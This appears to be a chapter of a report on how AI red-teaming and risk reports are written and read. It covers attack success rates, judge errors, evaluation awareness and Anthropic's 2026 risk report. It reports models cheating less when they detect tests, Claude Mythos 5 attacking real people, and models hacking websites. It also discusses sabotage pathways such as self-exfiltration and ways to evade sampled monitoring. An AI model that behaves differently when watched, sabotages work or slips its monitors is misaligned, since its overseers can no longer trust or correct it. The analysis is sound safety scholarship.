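An answer counted as a success only if a tester flagged it, with a reason, and an annotator then accepted it. In-person testers flagged 2,209 answers, and annotators rejected or disputed about two in five. IMDA acknowledges that these judgements were subjective. Annotators had half a day's training and could only choose yes or no, though some would have preferred a scale. IMDA also concludes that having several people judge each regional-language answer would have helped.

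The report groups its findings by type of bias and does not grade their severity. A one-word answer naming Shanghai as a rich city and an answer linking immigrant neighbourhoods to crime both count as successes. The report does not give separate results for each model because testers used different prompts on each, which would have made a ranking unfair. As a result, a developer cannot tell which failures came from its own model.

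IMDA makes recommendations to developers, policymakers and users but records no fixes or retests, which is understandable because other organisations own the models. The report's list of limitations is better than most of its other details. IMDA notes that a model forced to choose between two ethnic groups may pick the first one mentioned, and that testers could check this by reversing the order. A less obvious gap arose because participants chose the categories by vote. No country put disability or sexual orientation in its top three, so neither had its own category.

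The report has no overall judgment of residual risk and no named approver. It can help someone decide which languages need better safeguards and where to build new benchmarks, but it could not support a decision to release any of the four models, and IMDA doesn't present it as a basis for one.

Later exercises have tried other ways of judging success. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract hidden "flags" from simulated apps, and a valid flag counted as a success. This prevents most disputes about whether an attack succeeded, but it works only for harms such as data leaks. IMDA also found that an app could withhold its data once and then reveal it when given the same prompt again, a good reason to record how often testers repeated each attack.

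*To Err is AI* (2024) describes another rule, used at DEF CON that year. Testers of OLMo, an open language model, won cash if they convinced a panel from its safety programme that the model's public documentation needed to disclose more. A successful submission could therefore lead directly to a correction. However, a developer's panel has some reason to defend what the developer has already published.

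### What the shorter form drops

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card covers robustness in about four pages, split between jailbreaks and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material the model reads). It specifies the automated jailbreak tests well.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* gives much less detail about the work of human testers. It mentions "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" and adds that the company repeated attacks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated red teaming. The passage does not give the number of testers, the hours they worked, the failures they found, how serious those failures were or which fixes worked. OpenAI concludes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. That would help a customer choose between the two, but not decide whether either is robust enough.

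Figures for effort alone do not show what red-teaming achieved. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported spending over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. That is equivalent to running one A100 chip, a common unit for AI computing, for about 80 years. To judge the result, an outsider would also need to know how many jailbreaks the search found and how many still worked after the fixes.

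A longer report can follow a single finding from discovery to retest, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) does for one of OpenAI's newest models. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It had tested several variants of the model, including one without the product's separate filters. That variant refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. Earlier models tested in the same way had refused all of them.

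OpenAI sent updated configurations on 6 November, and an updated variant without the filters refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release.

The variants with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout. If SecureBio had tested only those, it would have reported a perfect score and missed the weak layer beneath the filters. That layer matters because an attacker may get past the filters, and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers. The retest is also limited, because SecureBio reports the improvement on the same benchmark that had exposed the problem. A model that refuses every request in that benchmark may still comply with new versions of them, so a retest should include attacks that the engineers have not seen.

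### Grading and separating sensitive findings

A severity grade usually combines how bad an outcome could be with how easily someone could bring it about. Computer security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. It fits AI findings only partly, because it measures impact as damage to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a chatbot that gives a user dangerous instructions may damage none of these.

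AI red teams need their own scale for rating findings, preferably defined before testing starts. It should rate how harmful an output is separately from how easily testers produced it. For example, one tester might get a slur from a chatbot with the first prompt, while a specialist gets dangerous instructions after two days of work. Averaging the two ratings might put both findings in the middle of the scale, even though the slur needs a routine fix and the instructions may be a reason to delay release.

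The grade can also determine who sees the details. A minor finding can go into the main report with the full exchange. For a serious finding, the main report needs only a general description, and the exact prompts and answers can go into a *restricted annex*, a separate file with a list of permitted readers, such as the engineers working on the fix and the executive who must accept the risk. The main report should mention the annex and give the number of findings in it. Otherwise people will assume that the main report lists every finding.

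A public summary can leave out still more and remain informative. Suppose testers get past a filter by spreading a forbidden request over a long conversation. The developer could publish that two out of five specialists succeeded, that each needed several hours, that the team graded the finding as severe, and that 50 further attempts failed after a fix. The summary would omit the wording, the order of the messages and the model's answers.

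### How much to publish

Developers have good reasons to withhold some findings. A working attack on a public model helps anyone who wants to misuse it, may also work on other companies' models, and can take weeks to fix. Feffer and colleagues accept that published attacks may inspire imitators, and add that a complete set of results could overwhelm the people it is meant to inform. They also cite Wood and Duggan's warning, from computer security, that treating red teaming as an audit may make people share less about the weaknesses they know of. A team that expects its full report to be published may write a more cautious and less useful one.

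A customer such as a hospital cannot tell whether a red team looked at the harms it worries about unless the developer describes what the team tested and what it left out. Other developers can use published attacks to test their own models, which was one purpose of Anthropic's large release. Costs are also fairly safe to publish, and would help outside groups work out whether they could afford to run their own exercises.

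Publication can put pressure on developers too. Feffer and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data. The researchers told OpenAI privately and published 90 days later, and OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed only after publication. Feffer and colleagues call this a rare exception, because most weaknesses reported in other papers persisted even after they were published.

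The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because an attacker mainly wants the prompts and the model's answers. Customers and researchers can learn a great deal from details that are of little help to an attacker: the version tested, the hours testers spent, the rule for counting an attack as successful, the number of findings at each grade and the results of retests.

Unfixed failures and untested areas are difficult to disclose, because even a general description shows attackers where to look. A developer can reasonably delay disclosing them if it gives a reason and a date. A restricted annex also prevents outsiders from checking whether the public summary matches the evidence. Someone independent of the developer would have to read both and be free to report a mismatch.

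## What do red-teaming numbers show?

The most common figure in red-teaming results is the *attack success rate*, the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. It means little unless the reader knows what the testers counted as an attempt and as a success.

### What counts as an attempt

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, ran a public contest from 16 to 27 November 2026 in which people tried to break the safeguards of 26 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or about 2.8% per attempt. But about 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) achieved at least one break, and all 24 models in the published ranking were broken at least once. The break rate for those models ranged from 0.3% of attempts for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

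The 2.8% figure helps a developer estimate how many of a million hostile messages would get through, while the 26% figure is closer to the chance that a motivated member of the public has any success.

Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt, which makes attacks that take many messages look weak. An attack that always works, but only on the twentieth message, would score 5%. The number of breaks is also a poor measure of the number of weaknesses, because successful participants averaged 133 breaks each and many probably reused whatever had worked before. They also had money at stake. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prizes for the relaunched contest platform.

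### Repeated attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table shows this probability for three rates from the contest.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (hardest model) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
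| 2.8% (all attempts) | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 11.4% (easiest model) | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the formula holds, a success rate of 0.3% therefore offers little protection against someone who can try a thousand times, but the contest results suggest that the formula often fails. Participants averaged about 1,260 attempts. If each attempt had a 2.8% chance of success, nearly all participants should have succeeded, yet 74% never did. Some no doubt gave up after a few messages, but skill must also have mattered.

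Real attempts depend on one another. An attacker who learns from each refusal gets better, so the formula may understate the risk. Someone who keeps rewording a bad idea gains little from the extra attempts. Requests also differ in difficulty. If 3 requests in every 1,000 always work and the rest never do, the average rate is still 0.3%, but repeating a randomly chosen request 1,000 times has only a 0.3% chance of ever succeeding. In a real product, the developer may also ban the account long before the thousandth try.

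Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that the average success rate can stay the same while the risk from repeated attempts grows. They put 100 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 models, 49 times under each of 49 settings, some of which made the models' choice of words more random. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose at much lower levels of randomness, because added randomness gave a small chance to many requests that previously had almost none.

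Repeating a harmful request can get a harmful answer even without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama 2 model 50 undisguised harmful requests. None produced a harmful answer in the main test. When they asked each request 100 times at a common default setting, an automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and a rough check by hand put the figure at about 42%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates do not apply to current products. But a developer that tests each request only once could miss the same weakness in a newer model.

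### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say that success rates should be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which a new attack had succeeded on 89% of requests and an established rival on 31%. The new attack generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one, while the rival generated only one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the gap may be due more to the number of tries than to the method. In another test, the researchers repeated undisguised requests 50 times each and succeeded on 83% of them. A comparison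 of 17 jailbreaks had reported 88% for the best one against the same model, although it used a different judge.

Changing the number of tries can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that wraps it in layers of fiction. On Vicuna, a small open model, the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests and the fiction attack on 32%. When they allowed each attack at most five responses per request, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the fiction attack's rose to 66%. The limit also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

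The requests also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one widely used set of "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Of the set's ten requests on political activities, there was only one that a model would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy by answering. A high attack success rate on such a set mostly reflects poorly chosen requests.

Safeguards can differ between the models in a ranking, too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to estimate what a motivated attacker would face, but it can't show whether a closed model scores better because of its training or because of the filters around it. The index also combines refusals of harmful requests with answers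 to harmless ones, so two models with the same score may not resist attacks equally well.

### Errors by the judge

The method used to judge whether an attack succeeded can affect the reported success rate more than the attack itself. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and tested them on three small models. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when another AI model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. They read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The 96.0% therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker would get useful help. The 2.7% may also be wrong, because they had not validated the stricter judge.

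Even a fairly good judge distorts low success rates. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of successes and miscounts 2% of failures as successes. In 10,000 attempts, it would catch 90 of the 100 real successes and miscount 198 of the 9,900 failures. The report would give 288 successes, or about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of them would be false.

If the error rates are known, the reader can work backwards. The true rate is the reported rate minus the false-positive rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-positive rate:

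(2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 1%

This correction is very sensitive to the judge's error rates. If the judge counts 1% of failures as successes instead of 2%, the same reported figure implies a true rate of about 2.1%. When successes are rare, it often takes less work to have a person check every reported success, along with a random sample of the reported failures to find successes the judge missed.

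A judge can make different kinds of mistakes on different models, so using the same judge for every model does not make the errors cancel. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. In a real case they cite, judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. Repeated attempts also make at least one false positive more likely. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers has an 87% chance of flagging at least one out of 100.

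Some evaluators state whether their figures are likely to be too high or too low. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) revised an automated monitor that detects cheating several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against examples that people had found. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases.

### When every attack fails

When a red team records no successes, the true success rate may still be above zero, and the usual question is how high it could plausibly be. If each of n independent attempts has probability p of success, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n. Zero successes in 300 attempts are thus compatible with a rate of about 1%, or about 10,000 successes in a million similar attempts.

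In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July paper from the research arm of the security company APIsec, Kaur (2026) asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model gives harmful answers at a given rate and that it gives them at half that rate, and calculates how much more likely a clean result is under the lower rate.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. In a test of that size, a model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to give no harmful answers as one that fails 1% of the time. For failure rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3. A test with no harmful answers is therefore strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. The next table, from Kaur's figures, shows the chance that a model with a known failure rate gives no harmful answers.

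| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

Kaur then examined eight public test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven were big enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure. None was big enough to reliably detect an improvement from 1% to 0.5%, which would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. For failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not double the odds in favour of the safer hypothesis. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur calculated these results from suite sizes and assumed failure rates, so they do not show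 how any actual model would perform.

Kaur claims that with 520 prompts and a failure rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results are reassuring. A model with that rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, and a model with half the rate two or three times, so even a single failure favours the lower rate. The comparison gives no reason to dismiss the failure itself. Kaur notes separately that one reproducible harmful answer proves the model can produce it, which no clean result can refute.

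All of these bounds assume independent attempts, but test suites often contain many versions of the same prompt. By Kaur's formula, if prompts come in groups of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones. Results also depend on whether a report counts prompts or responses. Anthropic's card for Claude 2 reported harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each. Users receive responses, and readers can't calculate from the card what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

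The problem is greater for skilled human testers. Kaur counts an expert's campaign of 100 messages, each shaped by the previous reply, as a single trial. If five experts each run one campaign and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns is 45%.

A single campaign can provide far more evidence than a single prompt. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One campaign that fails to break the model then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts do for a failure rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would instead break the acceptable model 85% of the time, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than that single one. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that a test is good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. To find out, testers need to run the same procedure on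 a model they know to be vulnerable and on one they have good reason to consider safe, which is harder to arrange.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness also makes it less certain that a clean test result will carry over to real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

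A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a narrower measure that Anthropic used in its own audit. Investigators examined the model's internal activity for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust the other results.

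A small experiment shows how the effect might be measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the difference holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised could understate its cheating about fivefold.

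Believing it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

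Good results are harder to use. Suppose a model shows no misbehaviour in 300 tests, but in 96% of them it considers that it might be under evaluation. In the worst case, it behaves well only when it has that suspicion. Then only the other 12 tests show how it behaves without it, and the 95% upper bound on its misbehaviour rate rises from 1% to about 22%. This may well be too pessimistic, since a model this suspicious may also suspect a test in real use. More tests of the same kind would not settle the matter because, as Kaur points out, a thousand results can depend on a single decision if the model adopts one policy whenever it detects a test.

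AISI expects developers to rely heavily on monitors that read a model's actions and reasoning, but these monitors may also become less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

### The figures to report

Success rates can also hide real progress. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, so a success rate counted by system would have been 100% throughout.

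Alongside its account of the testers, versions and safeguards, a red-teaming report should therefore give these figures:

- **Attempts and successes:** whole numbers, with the unit (message, conversation, request or campaign), and the number of distinct requests and of responses per request behind them.
- **Effort:** the share of requests or campaigns that succeeded after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and the time and cost of the first success.
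- **Baseline:** the result for undisguised requests with the same number of attempts.
- **Judge error:** the shares of successes missed and failures miscounted, for each model and type of attack.
- **Uncertainty:** a 95% interval that allows for related attempts, or an upper bound if nothing succeeded.
- **Known vulnerable model:** how often the same procedure succeeded against it.
- **Evaluation awareness:** how often the model suspected a test, and how results changed when testers added or removed signs of one.

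A report on a small exercise can give these figures in a few sentences. It might state that eight specialists each ran one ten-hour campaign and that three succeeded, the fastest in four hours. It could add that the 95% interval for the success rate of such campaigns runs from about 9% to 76%. If all eight had failed, the upper bound would still be 31%.

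## How do evaluation reports and risk reports differ from cards?

Suppose a developer gives a new model 200 questions about virology experiments, and the model answers 62% of them correctly. A system card would probably list that score beside the previous model's and add a sentence on whether the new model crosses a capability threshold. An evaluation report on the same test would include a sample question, the marking scheme, which safeguards were turned off and how human experts scored, so that someone else could check the result and perhaps repeat the test. A risk report would use the 62% as one piece of evidence among many in an argument about whether the developer's models could help someone cause a catastrophe.

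Cards, evaluation reports and risk reports tend to have different flaws. Cards mostly omit information. An evaluation report can describe a poor test in full detail, and a risk report can contain bad reasoning even when the tests it relies on are good.

### STREAM and the reporting of single tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 questions in six categories, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to a test that uses one kind of grader.

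1. **Threat relevance:** Which ability and which threat does the test concern? What score would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying ability? What do a typical question and answer look like?
2. **Construction and grading:** How many questions are there, in what format, and who checked the marking criteria? If people did the marking, who were they and how often did they agree? If a model did it, did anyone compare its marks with those of people or other models?
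3. **Elicitation:** This is the effort made in a test to draw out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools or extra training. Which version did the evaluators test, with which safeguards on, and what techniques did they use?
4. **Model performance:** What were the average or best scores, how uncertain are they, how many runs do they come from, and what happened under other conditions?
5. **Baseline:** How well did people do, who were they, and how did their test differ from the model's? If there was no human comparison, why not, and what did the evaluators use instead?
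6. **Interpretation:** What does the developer conclude, and what evidence would prove it wrong? How does it expect models to perform in the near future? How long did staff have to study the results before deployment, and did they disagree about them?

The elicitation questions are useful because, as McCaslin and colleagues note, readers often can't tell whether a model that scores badly lacks the ability, was tested with too little effort, or was blocked by a safeguard. The questions on construction reveal changes to familiar tests. For o3, OpenAI made a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols open-ended. The test became harder and more realistic, but readers need to know about such changes before they compare the score with anyone else's.

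Interpretation is the most demanding category, because developers are asked to commit in advance to what a score would mean. A developer that has written that a score under 50% would rule out a dangerous ability will find it awkward to explain away a 62%. The question about time is also useful, because McCaslin and colleagues describe teams testing models under intense commercial pressure, which makes errors more likely. A reader may reasonably trust a conclusion less if staff reached it over a weekend.

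STREAM has a minimum level of reporting and a fuller one. The difference matters because a developer can answer most of these questions with very little detail. For example, "We compared the model with experts" answers the question about human performance, but a reader learns far more from knowing how many virologists took part, how experienced they were and how much time they had.

McCaslin and colleagues make clear that the standard covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could fully report a flawed test, such as one whose answers had leaked into the training data, or one that measures textbook knowledge when the real obstacle is laboratory skill. A high grade therefore means that readers have the information they need to find such flaws. They may still be unable to repeat the test, because the questions or the tested version of the model may be private.

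The first version of STREAM is for benchmarks. Red teaming and *uplift studies*, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it, need somewhat different questions. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend the standard to other subjects such as cybersecurity.

In biology, a sample question can also be dangerous in itself. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave such details out, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and include the body's statement in the report. Readers still can't check the details themselves, but they no longer have to rely on the developer alone.

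### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

STREAM includes questions about the people who grade the answers, but not about who ran the evaluation, who paid for it or how independent the evaluators were. Audit Cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed in 2025, record who evaluated a model and under what conditions. The examples McCaslin and colleagues give are the evaluators' computing resources, their access to data, and any independent check on their work, such as peer review or an audit trail.

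These details matter for the same reason that testers' hours and access matter in a red-teaming report, and an audit card would put them in one place.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built software, described in *Evaluation Cards*, that collects published results and combines them with information about the models and benchmarks. It is meant to help readers, because scores for one model may be scattered across leaderboards, model cards, papers and company blogs, often under slightly different names. The software uses results that are already published because developers have been slow to adopt new forms that repeat work they have already done.

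The software traces each score through up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite that combines several of them, the individual benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and the scoring rule. One example is the statement that GPT-5 achieved 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems. The full path shows that this was the accuracy Artificial Analysis reported for the advanced part of MATH-500, so comparing it with another model's score on all of MATH would mean comparing results from different tests.

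Each card then shows whether the settings needed to reproduce a result are missing, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether different reports of it agree. Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to nearly 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks:

- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic setting was missing.
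- Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the relevant fields and developers 0.0%.
- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the cards call for.
- Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

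The last two findings are most worrying when combined. Almost no scores have a second source, and when one exists, the two scores differ noticeably about half the time. Scores with a second source may not be typical, though, because people have more reason to repeat a result they doubt.

The 10.7% figure warrants more caution. Reuel and colleagues derived their framework from 730 recommendations in 52 papers, and few evaluators would follow all of them. Some of the missing details may also be in a long PDF but not in the databases the software reads. The figure is therefore better evidence that details are hard for readers to find than that people ran the tests carelessly.

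Unlike STREAM, Evaluation Cards can't show whether a developer decided in advance what score would count as dangerous, because they draw on already published material. Reuel and colleagues leave such decisions to other records, such as a test plan registered publicly before testing begins.

### The argument of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Even a complete set of evaluation reports does not show how dangerous the models are overall. To assess that, someone has to decide how a model could cause serious harm, which tests are relevant to each possibility, and how much the safeguards would help.

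Anthropic published a pilot risk report in October 2025, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is far longer, at 186 pages. It covers misalignment, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its cut-off date is 15 July.

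The misalignment section mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. The fear is that a model with wide access inside an organisation might deliberately tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen. A model might hold back effort on safety research or actively undermine it. It might plant flaws in code, or corrupt training data, to help future misaligned models. It might copy itself to outside computers or run unauthorised copies inside the company. It might also interfere with other AI developers or with governments.

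This scope excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the scope is too narrow, because a model can do great damage incidentally while pursuing an ordinary goal.

#### How the terms fit together

Anthropic sorts misalignment by whether the company has reason to think it exists ("known" or "unknown") and by how widely it appears. "Pervasive" misalignment affects many kinds of input, so it should show up in training or testing. "Context-dependent" misalignment is narrow enough that testers could plausibly miss it. For each kind, the risk is a product of three terms:

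risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Most of the numbered claims in the section set a level for one or more of these terms.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No level given | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
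| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included with probability | Low (Claim 5) |

Two more claims cover what the table omits. Claim 7 is that the list of eight pathways is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Mowshowitz calls the breakdown an accounting identity, true by definition but helpful only if someone can measure the terms. That criticism is fair, but the breakdown still shows where the argument is most vulnerable. For unknown pervasive misalignment, nearly all the reassurance comes from the judgment that such misalignment probably doesn't exist.

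#### From claims to evidence

Much of the argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. The evidence comes from tests in which models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, at keeping incriminating thoughts out of the chain of thought, and at disguising their actions. But a model that was good at hiding things might also hide that ability during the tests. If the claim is true, Anthropic can treat the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims fail if this one does.

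Anthropic argues that the misaligned behaviour it has seen came mostly from models trying to finish a task, without signs of a hidden aim. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts from a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute. Those transcripts could have considerably strengthened or weakened Anthropic's claim, so the conclusion was more provisional than the word "low" suggests.

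Anthropic uses several kinds of evidence to support Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Earlier models trained in similar ways had shown no such misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the misalignment was easy to notice, although Anthropic became less sure of this argument after failures at OpenAI led to a hack of Hugging Face. Anthropic also considers its training unlikely to produce a model that behaves well during training and badly afterwards, and its alignment assessment gave the model many chances to misbehave.

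The alignment assessment is vulnerable to evaluation awareness. Anthropic argues that this only partially undermines its tests. Mowshowitz expects it to undermine them much more if the model is dangerous, which is the case that matters. He also worries that a company that knows what it will measure tends to train for it. Claude raised a similar concern when Anthropic had it review the argument.

*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, raises another possibility, that a model with largely benign motivations could develop dangerous ones during deployment. Tests before release can't rule that out. The paper says the risk report on Claude Mythos treats the problem reasonably but other risk reports neglect it.

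Anthropic makes a weaker version of the same case about context-dependent misalignment, and has less confidence in it. Mowshowitz doubts that the distinction is very reassuring, because the context could be a situation that the model confidently classifies as not being a test.

#### Whether monitoring would catch sabotage

For most reversible harms inside the company, Claim 5 depends on four conditions: a model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, some of those attempts would be monitored, staff would notice at least one, and they would then stop the rest.

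This could work because the chance of detection rises with the number of sabotage attempts. If monitors check a share *m* of a model's actions and recognise a share *d* of the sabotage they see, the chance of catching at least one of *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *md*)^*n*. If *m* is 25% and *d* is 50%, the chance of detection would be 74% for ten attempts and 99.9% for fifty.

One of Anthropic's monitors checks a 25% sample of potentially consequential actions in the most common coding tools. The 50% figure is only an assumption, and the formula depends even more on the attempts being independent. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that a model sufficiently aware of its situation could predict some of the gaps in coverage, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. A filter that cuts false alarms about 185-fold also discards most of the real problems in two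 of the reported tests. Repeated attempts will still expose a saboteur if the missed cases are random, but if they follow a pattern, a model could avoid detection indefinitely by keeping its actions within that pattern.

Mowshowitz's best evidence against the claim comes from Anthropic's own record. During an evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Nobody noticed until events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to do a large review of past records. This shows that misbehaviour can remain unnoticed in the logs, though it doesn't prove that staff would miss a sustained campaign of sabotage.

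Irreversible acts need a separate argument, because catching later attempts doesn't help if the first one succeeded. Anthropic relies here on detecting and containing an escaped or unauthorised copy. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing, especially for future models. Anthropic is less confident about unknown pervasive misalignment, where it calls prevention only "somewhat likely". If the company has failed to notice that a model is misaligned across many situations, its monitors may well be failing too.

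#### The rating and its limits

From these claims, Anthropic concludes that the risk through the eight pathways would be "very low". It rates the overall risk as "low" because of increased uncertainty and recent cybersecurity incidents, though it thinks the arguments probably still support "very low".

Mowshowitz objects to that view because Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment alone as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. He leans towards "medium" for the overall risk. The disagreement is hard to settle because, as he notes, the ratings have no strict definitions, so readers can't calculate from the report how much more likely a catastrophe has become now that the rating is "low".

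Anthropic lists four limitations:

- Models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- Evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

These admissions are serious because each would weaken a claim that the rating relies on. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. Raising the rating by one step partly answers that complaint. Anthropic would answer it more fully by stating what it would conclude if Claim 1 turned out to be false.

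### What survives the summary

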